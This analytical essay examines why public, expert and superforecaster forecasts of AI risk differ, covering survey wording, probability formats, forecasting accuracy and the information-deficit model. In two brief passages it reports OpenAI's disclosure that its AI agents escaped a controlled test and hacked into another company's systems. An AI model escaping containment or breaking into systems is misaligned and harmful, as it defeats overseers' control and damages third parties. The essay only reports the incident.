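The public is more worried about AI than experts are, but thinks serious harm from AI is much less likely. In the 2026 surveys, the public, experts and superforecasters all answered several related questions, and their answers help explain why.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
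| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 42% | 58% | 70% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 49% | 73% | 70% |
| AI will make people worse at forming relationships | 67% | 68% | 51% |
| Year AI can do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The first row shows the median probabilities that forecasters gave, and the next three show the share of each group that agreed.

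Part of the answer may be that LEAP's public sample is more hopeful about AI than the country as a whole. In Pew's 2024 survey, only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 42% of LEAP's public. The experts in the two studies gave almost the same answer (56% and 58%), so wording or timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A more hopeful group may well give lower probabilities of disaster than the country would. This can't be the full explanation, though, because LEAP's public is still less positive about AI than LEAP's experts are.

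The public also expects less capable AI than experts do, and less capable AI should cause fewer disasters. Experts' own forecasts of catastrophe follow this pattern, rising fivefold when they assume rapid progress. Asking everyone to assume the same rate of progress would test whether this explains the gap between the two groups' forecasts. If the public's probabilities then matched the experts', the two groups would disagree about what AI will be able to do, rather than about how dangerous a given AI is.

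Expecting weaker AI explains why people might see little benefit in it, but not why they are worried. The best evidence that fear of a disaster is separate from a gloomy view of AI is that superforecasters gave the highest probability of a major harm event and were also the most likely to think AI will be good for the country. Experts also expect large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Someone who expects benefits that large can accept a high chance of a disaster that kills 50 people, while someone who expects little from AI has less reason to accept even a 35% chance.

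The disaster question also leaves out much of what people worry about, because it counts only single events that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion. Two thirds of the public expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships, which wouldn't count. Many job losses wouldn't count either, unless they happened as a single event costing that much. A person could therefore give a disaster a very low probability and still believe AI is making life worse.

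Some of the gap may also come from asking people for percentages, since the format of a probability question can change their answers a great deal.

None of these explanations depends on anyone being confused. The difference in expected benefits seems the strongest, because it accounts for the superforecasters as well as the public.

### Who has been more accurate

The longest record for checking the accuracy of such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains on 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. *Announcing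 “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, compared with 9% for superforecasters. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%.

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the forecasters' scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and those on three AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

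The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

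A comparison group of educated members of the public was far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is like the difference between the middle of a class and the bottom 3%. This is a good reason to give the public's 35% less weight than the other two figures. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. For the chance of an unprecedented AI disaster, a rule like that would give an estimate closer to the public's than to the experts'.

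LEAP is young, but one result has already exceeded the public's median forecast. In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The public's median was 3 hours, the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing group METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

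### The Millennium Prize forecasts

One LEAP question shows how badly well-informed people can misjudge AI. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Between August and September 2025, LEAP's forecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. It adds that superforecasters and the public "largely predict similarly", so all three groups thought early success was unlikely.

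The sceptics had sensible reasons. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and several forecasters thought AI would need an entirely new design before it could produce the necessary ideas. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do this kind of creative work at all. The optimists pointed to the Olympiad results and to a hint from the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

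The first success came within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, on 8 September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations specialising in such proofs endorsed it the next day.

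In mathematics, AI has already surpassed LEAP's slow scenario for 2030, in which AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. The critics who thought that scenario too ambitious were wrong on this point, although they may still be right about household robots.

It is less clear whether the LEAP question has formally resolved. Under its rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report that someone has found a solution, and most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), Clay is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. LEAP's rules don't require Clay to award the prize, so the question could still resolve as yes by the end of 2027. Some forecasters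 seem to have missed this, since they gave Clay's minimum two-year wait before paying as one reason for their low probabilities. Without a report from Clay, the question resolves as no, even though the proofs exist.

### From mathematics to catastrophe

The proofs surprised all three groups, but they can't show which group forecasts better, because the groups had given similar probabilities. They do help to compare individual forecasters. A tenth of the experts gave at least a 44.5% chance of success by 2027, while a quarter gave 3% or less. Someone who said 44.5% gave success by then about 15 times the probability that someone who said 3% did, so a success would favour the higher forecast by that ratio.

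The harm forecasts are much closer together. Experts put the chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 at 62%, and the public puts it at 35%. A disaster would favour the experts' forecast by only about 1.8 to 1, and the absence of one would favour the public's by 65 to 38, or about 1.7 to 1. Someone who began with equal trust in both groups would end up roughly 64% confident in the group whose forecast was favoured, and might have to wait 24 years for the result.

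For rarer events, there is almost no evidence about whose forecasts are better. Suppose one person gives a global catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't happen, the outcome favours the first person by only 99 to 95. A long record on other questions could help, but only if people who are accurate on those questions also tend to judge catastrophic risks well. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The four AI surprises in that tournament also count for less than four separate tests, because they all came from AI models improving faster than people expected.

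Those surprises were about what AI can do, not about harm. They matter for risk mainly because experts think faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. If AI keeps progressing faster than forecast, the experts' estimate for 2100 should move away from the 2% of the slow scenario and towards the 10% of the rapid one. No resolved question has tested whether 2% and 10% are good estimates.

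## The view that the gap depends on how the question is put

Some of the apparent gap between public and expert opinion exists because pollsters ask the two groups different questions, most clearly about human extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers for their one greatest worry, 3% named existential risk. Comparing these figures makes the public seem far more worried than the researchers, but the researchers could name only one worry.

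On other questions, experts seem more worried and the public less so. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of American voters think extinction from AI is likely.

| Question about AI and extinction | Who answered | Result | Source |
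|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | US adults, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Is extinction from AI likely? | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% say it is | Jain |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | AI researchers, 2024 | 3% name existential risk | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| How probable is extinction or similar disempowerment? | AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% | AI Impacts |
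| How probable is extinction by 2100, as a percentage? | College graduates | Median 2% | 80,000 Hours |
| How probable is extinction by 2100, as "1 in X"? | The same college graduates | Median 1 in 30 million | 80,000 Hours |

### What each question measures

Suppose a hundred people hold the same views on AI: each thinks it has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, finds that somewhat concerning, and worries most about losing their job. If Quinnipiac polled them, it would report that 100% were concerned about human survival. If O'Donovan and colleagues asked for their greatest worry, 0% would name extinction. None of them would call extinction likely, and their median probability would be 5%. These results would look like a dispute, even though they came from asking people with the same views different questions.

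The real figures come from different groups, who may well disagree, but subtracting 3% from 73% doesn't show by how much. The 73% is the share of people who say they are at least somewhat concerned when a pollster raises the subject, while the 3% is the share who name it as their top worry without a prompt. The 5% is the median probability researchers gave, not a share of people. At least half of them gave 5% or more, and someone who believes that could easily tell Quinnipiac they were "somewhat concerned".

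The two groups may have different events in mind. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. An American who fears that terrorists will use AI to build a weapon could therefore be among the 73%, but a researcher with the same fear would probably not be among the 3%, because O'Donovan and colleagues had a separate category for malicious use.

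### Wording and answer options

Quinnipiac's wording made it easy to express concern. It asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and the 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. The polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. AI is a technology, so that 41% should include everyone who fears that AI will end humanity. YouGov surveyed people who had signed up to its panel, whereas Quinnipiac called random phone numbers, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

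The two polls also differ in how many people avoided taking a side, about 14% in YouGov's and about 2% in Quinnipiac's. Some people with no real opinion probably told Quinnipiac's interviewers they were "somewhat concerned" because that is a natural answer when a stranger asks about the end of the world.

People also accept statements they might never have thought of themselves. Android Central describes an October 2025 poll in which most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of respondents must have accepted both statements. The two are compatible, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still start a nuclear war, but it seems more likely that many people judged each statement separately and had no settled view of how AI might end the world.

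A middle option can change the results even more. In 2026 Gallup offered the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose it. Another 39% said it does more harm, and, as Roser notes, only 9% took the positive option. Quinnipiac offered no middle option when it asked about people's day-to-day lives, and 53% said more harm and 34% more good. So Gallup found fewer pessimists than Quinnipiac, but more than four for every optimist, while Quinnipiac found about three for every two. The questions weren't identical, but the middle option seems to attract mild optimists even more than mild pessimists. If one group were asked a question like Gallup's and another a question like Quinnipiac's, comparing their answers could create a gap in either direction.

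### Rating and ranking

People can call every risk serious when pollsters ask them to rate each one, but ranking forces them to choose. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 US citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Somebody who chose those three could not also choose AI, however worried they were about it.

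Jain's poll shows the same thing within a single group of people. Of the 3,008 voters polled, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 7% of those who thought it likely included AI, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

Jain's title goes too far in saying these voters "don't care". They may think extinction is far off, or that no politician can prevent it, and a person who can't pay the rent has good reason to put the economy first. Still, people who firmly believed AI would probably kill everyone should be much more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. Many of the 27% probably don't hold the belief very firmly.

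The researchers' 3% comes from an especially strict form of ranking, in which they could name only one worry and had no list to prompt them. A fairer comparison would be with Pew's 2025 open question, where the public's most common answer was also less dramatic than extinction.

### Putting a number on a very small chance

The most striking evidence that the gap depends on how the question is put comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance that it would go extinct by then because of AI.

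The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

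The figure of 1 in 30 million shouldn't be treated as what the public really thinks. The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Ezra Karger of the institute told 80,000 Hours that when a follow-up removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that was left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. Odds can also be confusing. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing "1 in X" figures because some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500, since 700 is the bigger number.

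The ratio between the median for AI and the median for all causes barely changed. It was two fifths when people answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no idea of how to express the danger as a number. This is a problem for using their figures in a cost-benefit analysis, but it matters less for learning which threats they take seriously.

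Experienced officials can have the same trouble. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and extinction, but put the chance at about 15%, three times the median in the AI Impacts survey. She might have counted as unconcerned in a poll but as an extreme pessimist in a forecast.

At the time of that interview, the institute hadn't tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. People who had already thought hard about the probability would probably lower their estimates less than the public did, but nobody knows how much less. In the tournament, AI experts gave a final median of 3%. If the institute had asked the experts for percentages and the public only for odds, it would have found that experts thought extinction from AI was 900,000 times more likely than the public did, and nearly all of that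 gap would have come from the difference in format.

### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

The same doubt applies to the best-known expert figure, the 5% from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports this figure from a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but has described the results only as "coming soon", so the 2023 figures appear to be the latest.

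O'Donovan and colleagues object to such forecasts in principle. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and that the question does not accommodate researchers who think about risk in other terms.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has a good answer to the suspicion that the median was 5% because worried researchers were more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 15% of those it contacted did so, a much higher share than in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

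But that last result can also count against the survey. If people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may just be a way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Grace doubts this, because a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would surely write 0% or 1%. The college graduates are a problem for this argument, because their median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that such a fall has been seen only once, and that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than those who hadn't. AI researchers also use probabilities at work, so they are probably less easily swayed than the graduates. But no one has tried the odds format on them, so the 5% could be much higher than what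 they believe.

The figure also covers more than extinction, because the question included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Grace acknowledges that some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and that the forecasts are unreliable and vary with the framing of the question. She defends asking because the answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and because governments have to act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

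Grace's first point seems right, even if the 5% is inaccurate. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that the figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement of the risk. But they go too far when they present their own 3% as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, because the 3% is compatible with the 5%. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is more careful, writing that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", given the replies about control and alignment.

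### What survives when both groups get the same question

If the gap came entirely from how it is measured, it would disappear whenever researchers asked both groups the same question. It nearly does for questions about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts began with a median of 6% for extinction from AI by 2100 and ended with 3% after months of discussion. The college graduates' 2% is a little lower than either figure, so the experts were the more worried group, the opposite of what one would expect from the 73% and the 3%. YouGov's question about technology ending the human race gives a similar result. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, most of whom won't be AI experts, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all Americans.

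Similar wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the AI researchers' 5%. But the audience had chosen to come, and the organisers had added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box. The result therefore doesn't show that the public is ten times as worried as AI researchers.

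"Don't know" answers can also create a gap, even when the wording is the same. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their work. 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers said yes, compared with 37% of the UK public in an earlier survey. The public appears less protective of creators because 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among those who gave an opinion, about 49% of both the public and the university researchers wanted explicit permission, as did about 45% of the industry researchers.

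The same correction, leaving out people who weren't sure, doesn't remove the gap over AI's benefits that Pew found with identical wording. It raises the share of the public who expected to benefit personally from 24% to about 36%, still less than half the experts' figure. It raises the share who were optimistic about AI's effect on the country only from 17% to 20%, far below the experts' share. The gap over job losses also appeared with identical wording.

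Disagreement about extreme risks can also persist when the wording is identical. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with rewards for good arguments. This gave them plenty of time to clear up what the question meant, but neither group changed the other's views much. The AI experts' final median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The public and experts also disagreed about a smaller AI disaster when the institute asked both the same question in a later panel.

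## The view that the public lacks information

Part of the gap between the public and AI experts remains even when both groups answer the same question. The obvious explanation is that experts worry less because they know more. This is a version of the deficit model, which Allum, Sturgis and colleagues describe in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008) as the view that people would like a technology more, and agree more with experts, if they understood the science. Social scientists mostly use the term as a criticism, but researchers can test the model's claims.

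### What the public may be missing

The first argument for the deficit model is that AI changes quickly. People who work in the field use the newest systems and know which old failures no longer happen. Someone who caught a free chatbot inventing a book two years ago remembers it accurately, but that system is no longer in use. This would explain why the public has tended to expect less progress than experts do.

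Survey results give direct evidence of gaps in what people know. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". According to OpenAI, its AI agents escaped a controlled test that summer and hacked into another company, and neither company knew at first. Some respondents may only have meant that AI needs a person to give it a task, but those who took the statement literally were wrong about something important. People were better informed about reliability. A majority knew that AI makes things up, and only 22.3% thought it makes the right decisions without supervision.

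Some of what people believe about AI also comes from fiction. Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* describes a University of Texas study of people who think films and television portray AI realistically. These people were more likely to picture AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches people. In an older survey, *Scary Robots*, 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots.

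Experts may also see benefits that others miss. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that 66% of people who were confident in their AI skills expected AI to help with parts of their job but leave its core intact, compared with 45% of less confident people. But confident people don't necessarily know more about AI, and those whose jobs suit AI may have become confident because AI helped them.

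### What AI researchers think the public gets wrong

Many AI researchers seem to hold some version of the deficit model. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their one greatest worry about AI, 5.4% named the public's misunderstanding of it. This was the fifth most common answer, ahead of bias, privacy and existential risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, adds that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning roughly in how society uses AI rather than in what researchers build.

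When these researchers say the public misunderstands AI, they often mean that people overestimate it, whereas the forecasts suggest that people underestimate it. One complained that people can't see that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods".

Researchers disagree among themselves, so they can't all be right about what the public fails to understand. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry most about extinction or control (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry most about hype (2% against 10%). A researcher who expects such systems may therefore think people are ignorant if they ignore the danger of extinction, while a colleague may think the same of people who believe in it.

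Researchers at companies were also more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But similar shares of researchers in companies, universities and the public sector said that most people don't understand those risks. The second view doesn't imply the first, since a person who doesn't understand a risk may worry about it too little.

### Whether people who know more worry less

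If the deficit model is right, people who know more about a technology should be more favourable to it. Allum and colleagues tested this for science in general by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included true-or-false questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. After adjusting for age, sex and education, people who scored one standard deviation above average on these questions were 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science and technology. This means that someone who scored higher than five in six people would, on average, be at about the 53rd percentile of favourability.

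The link between knowledge and attitudes was stronger for science in general (0.14) than for some particular technologies. General scientific knowledge had almost no relationship with attitudes to genetically modified food, and a slightly negative one with attitudes to environmental science. Knowledge of the relevant subject was more strongly related to attitudes. Allum and colleagues write that biology knowledge "restored" the link for modified food to about the strength found for science in general, but their coefficients add up to roughly 0.07, half that strength.

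None of these surveys was about AI, but they allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap knowledge could explain. In Pew's survey, 17% of the public and 56% of experts were positive about AI's effect on the country, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations if attitudes follow a bell curve. Suppose AI experts are three standard deviations more knowledgeable than the public, and each of those makes attitudes 0.14 standard deviations more positive. Knowledge would then explain about 0.4 of the 1.1, or a little over a third. Short quizzes measure knowledge badly, so the true link between knowledge and attitudes may be stronger. It could also be weaker, because people who already like science probably learn more of it.

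The best-known result on AI seems to contradict the deficit model. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave people multiple-choice tests about AI and found that those who scored lower said they were more willing to use it. Among 234 undergraduates, each extra correct answer out of 25 went with a drop of 0.05 on a five-point scale of willingness to have AI help write their assignments. The pattern also appeared in a representative sample of 1,006 Americans. In four polls, around two thirds or more of respondents predicted the opposite pattern, and all 36 executives at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

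Tully and colleagues think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. If a program can tell whether a joke is funny, they may assume it has a sense of humour, and find that wonderful. Someone who knows that the program is matching patterns finds it less magical. Consistent with this, the relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

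In one of the studies, Tully and colleagues also asked 1,000 people how capable they thought AI was and how much they feared its effect on humanity. Those with lower scores were more willing to use AI, but they rated it as less capable and feared it more. These two differences are in the direction the deficit model predicts, since AI experts also expect more from AI than the public does and are less worried overall. But the effects are small. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.11 between knowledge and fear, so differences in knowledge account for only about 1% of the differences in fear.

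Other research has more mixed results. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* finds that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can be more concerned about certain risks. Data privacy is probably one of them, since a 2025 review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reports that people who know more about AI are also more aware of how companies use their personal data. The review also cites some research in which people who were familiar with a task were less supportive of automating it. A radiographer, for instance, could know a lot about scans and still have doubts about AI reading them.

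Using AI doesn't reliably reassure people either. Roar News' *The Imminent Burst* describes a King's College London survey of 2,055 UK adults in which experience with AI was not associated with being comfortable about it. In the United States, chatbot use grew quickly between 2024 and early 2026, while concern about AI in daily life stayed level.

### What happens when researchers give people information

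Correlations can't show whether knowledge changes attitudes, so a better test is to give information to people chosen at random. The largest such experiments on AI risk test a complaint experts often make. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts said stories about superintelligence, many of them from science fiction, distract the public from what AI can do now and from more pressing problems.

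*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total, all recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between them.

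Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
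| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four results would probably have passed the usual significance test by chance.

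Reading about extinction made people take that risk more seriously, by about a quarter of a point out of five, but did not consistently make them take present harms less seriously. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the experts' complaint, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Throughout, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

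This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't displace other worries, at least in the minutes after people read them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a year of such headlines, or about whether politicians who spend their time on extinction neglect welfare algorithms. Ratings also make distraction hard to detect, because a person can rate one risk higher without rating another lower. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the harms, which is a stricter test, but they base their main conclusion on the ratings.

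Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, tested messages about AI. They similarly argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction. They were looking for messages that would engage the public, so their work isn't a neutral test of what well-informed people believe.

These experiments show that information can raise or lower concern, depending on its subject. They don't test the deficit model's main claim, that people would agree with experts if they knew what experts know. Five headlines can't give people that knowledge, though deliberative polls come closer.

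### The incidents of 2026

The summer of 2026 was something like a national experiment in giving the public more information about AI risk. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and in September a researcher left Anthropic over fear that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans then thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the poll began in March. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

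The news may have made people more worried, but the rise of three points from 36% in August could also be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, and if the August poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference between them is around four. The 69% figure doesn't show that the news caused the worry either, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to follow news about it.

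A longer comparison shows a larger change, but in only part of the population. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A second YouGov poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

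If the incidents themselves had persuaded people, conservatives should have become more worried too. They may have seen less of the news, or trusted it less, but then the effect of the information depended on who received it. Worry was measured only twice, three years apart, so the rise among liberals may also have begun well before the summer. Researchers could test this better by asking the same people the same question just before and after an incident, and comparing those who heard about it with those who didn't.

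### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance systems casts doubt on another assumption of the deficit model, that the people who are surest about a technology know the most about it. The engineers who tested the missiles knew how many judgments went into each accuracy figure, and were fairly uncertain about the figures. Officials and managers who relied on the figures without producing them were much more confident. People who distrusted the whole programme were also uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident group in the middle forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

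In AI, this idea suggests that the engineers who train a model may doubt it more than the executives who sell it or the ministers who want hospitals to buy it. Executives with few doubts could easily mistake the public's doubts for ignorance, even when the engineers share some of them.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports the certainty trough, and write that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. Their evidence is thin. They show that researchers disagree, but a group can be divided even when each member is certain. They also surveyed only researchers, so they can't compare researchers' certainty with that of managers or ministers. The certainty trough is a plausible warning against treating confidence as knowledge, but nobody has yet shown that it exists for AI.

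### What experts may not know

Experts can lack information too. Someone who designs a system to assess benefit claims may know its error rate precisely but not know what it is like to lose a month's rent because of an error, or how long it takes to reach someone who can correct it. Claimants and caseworkers are better placed to know these facts about the system's effects.

Employers and workers seem to differ in a similar way. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports British surveys in which seven in ten employers thought AI would make jobs easier and more interesting, compared with 35% of workers. Two thirds of employers thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 28% of the public. Workers may know less than employers about what their employers plan to buy, but they know more about which parts of their job they enjoy and what happens to the time a new tool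 saves.

For *How do people feel about AI* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners asked 3,513 UK adults about particular uses of AI, and deliberately included extra people with low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public overall. Roshni Modhvadia, who co-wrote the study, told Communications of the ACM that such tools disproportionately affect minority ethnic communities. If so, Black and Asian respondents have more reason to worry, and explaining how cameras match faces wouldn't remove that reason.

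Not every public worry comes from experience, however. In the same survey, 59% were concerned about using AI to decide who is eligible for welfare, up from 44% two years earlier, but only 18% had heard of this use. Most of those who were concerned must therefore have been reacting to the idea, probably drawing on what they already knew about benefit offices or computer errors. Modhvadia thinks people can understand what AI may mean for society without knowing the technical details. That seems right about the stakes, but people would need other evidence to know how often a particular system gets claims wrong.

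### Which parts of the gap information could close

The public's lack of information best explains why the two groups disagree about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Whether a computer drives better than a person, for example, is a factual question, and people who haven't followed the evidence are unlikely to know the answer. But learning more could make the public more worried. People who adopted the experts' view of progress might also adopt their higher forecasts of disaster. They might fear for more jobs too, since far more experts than members of the public expected AI to replace truck drivers.

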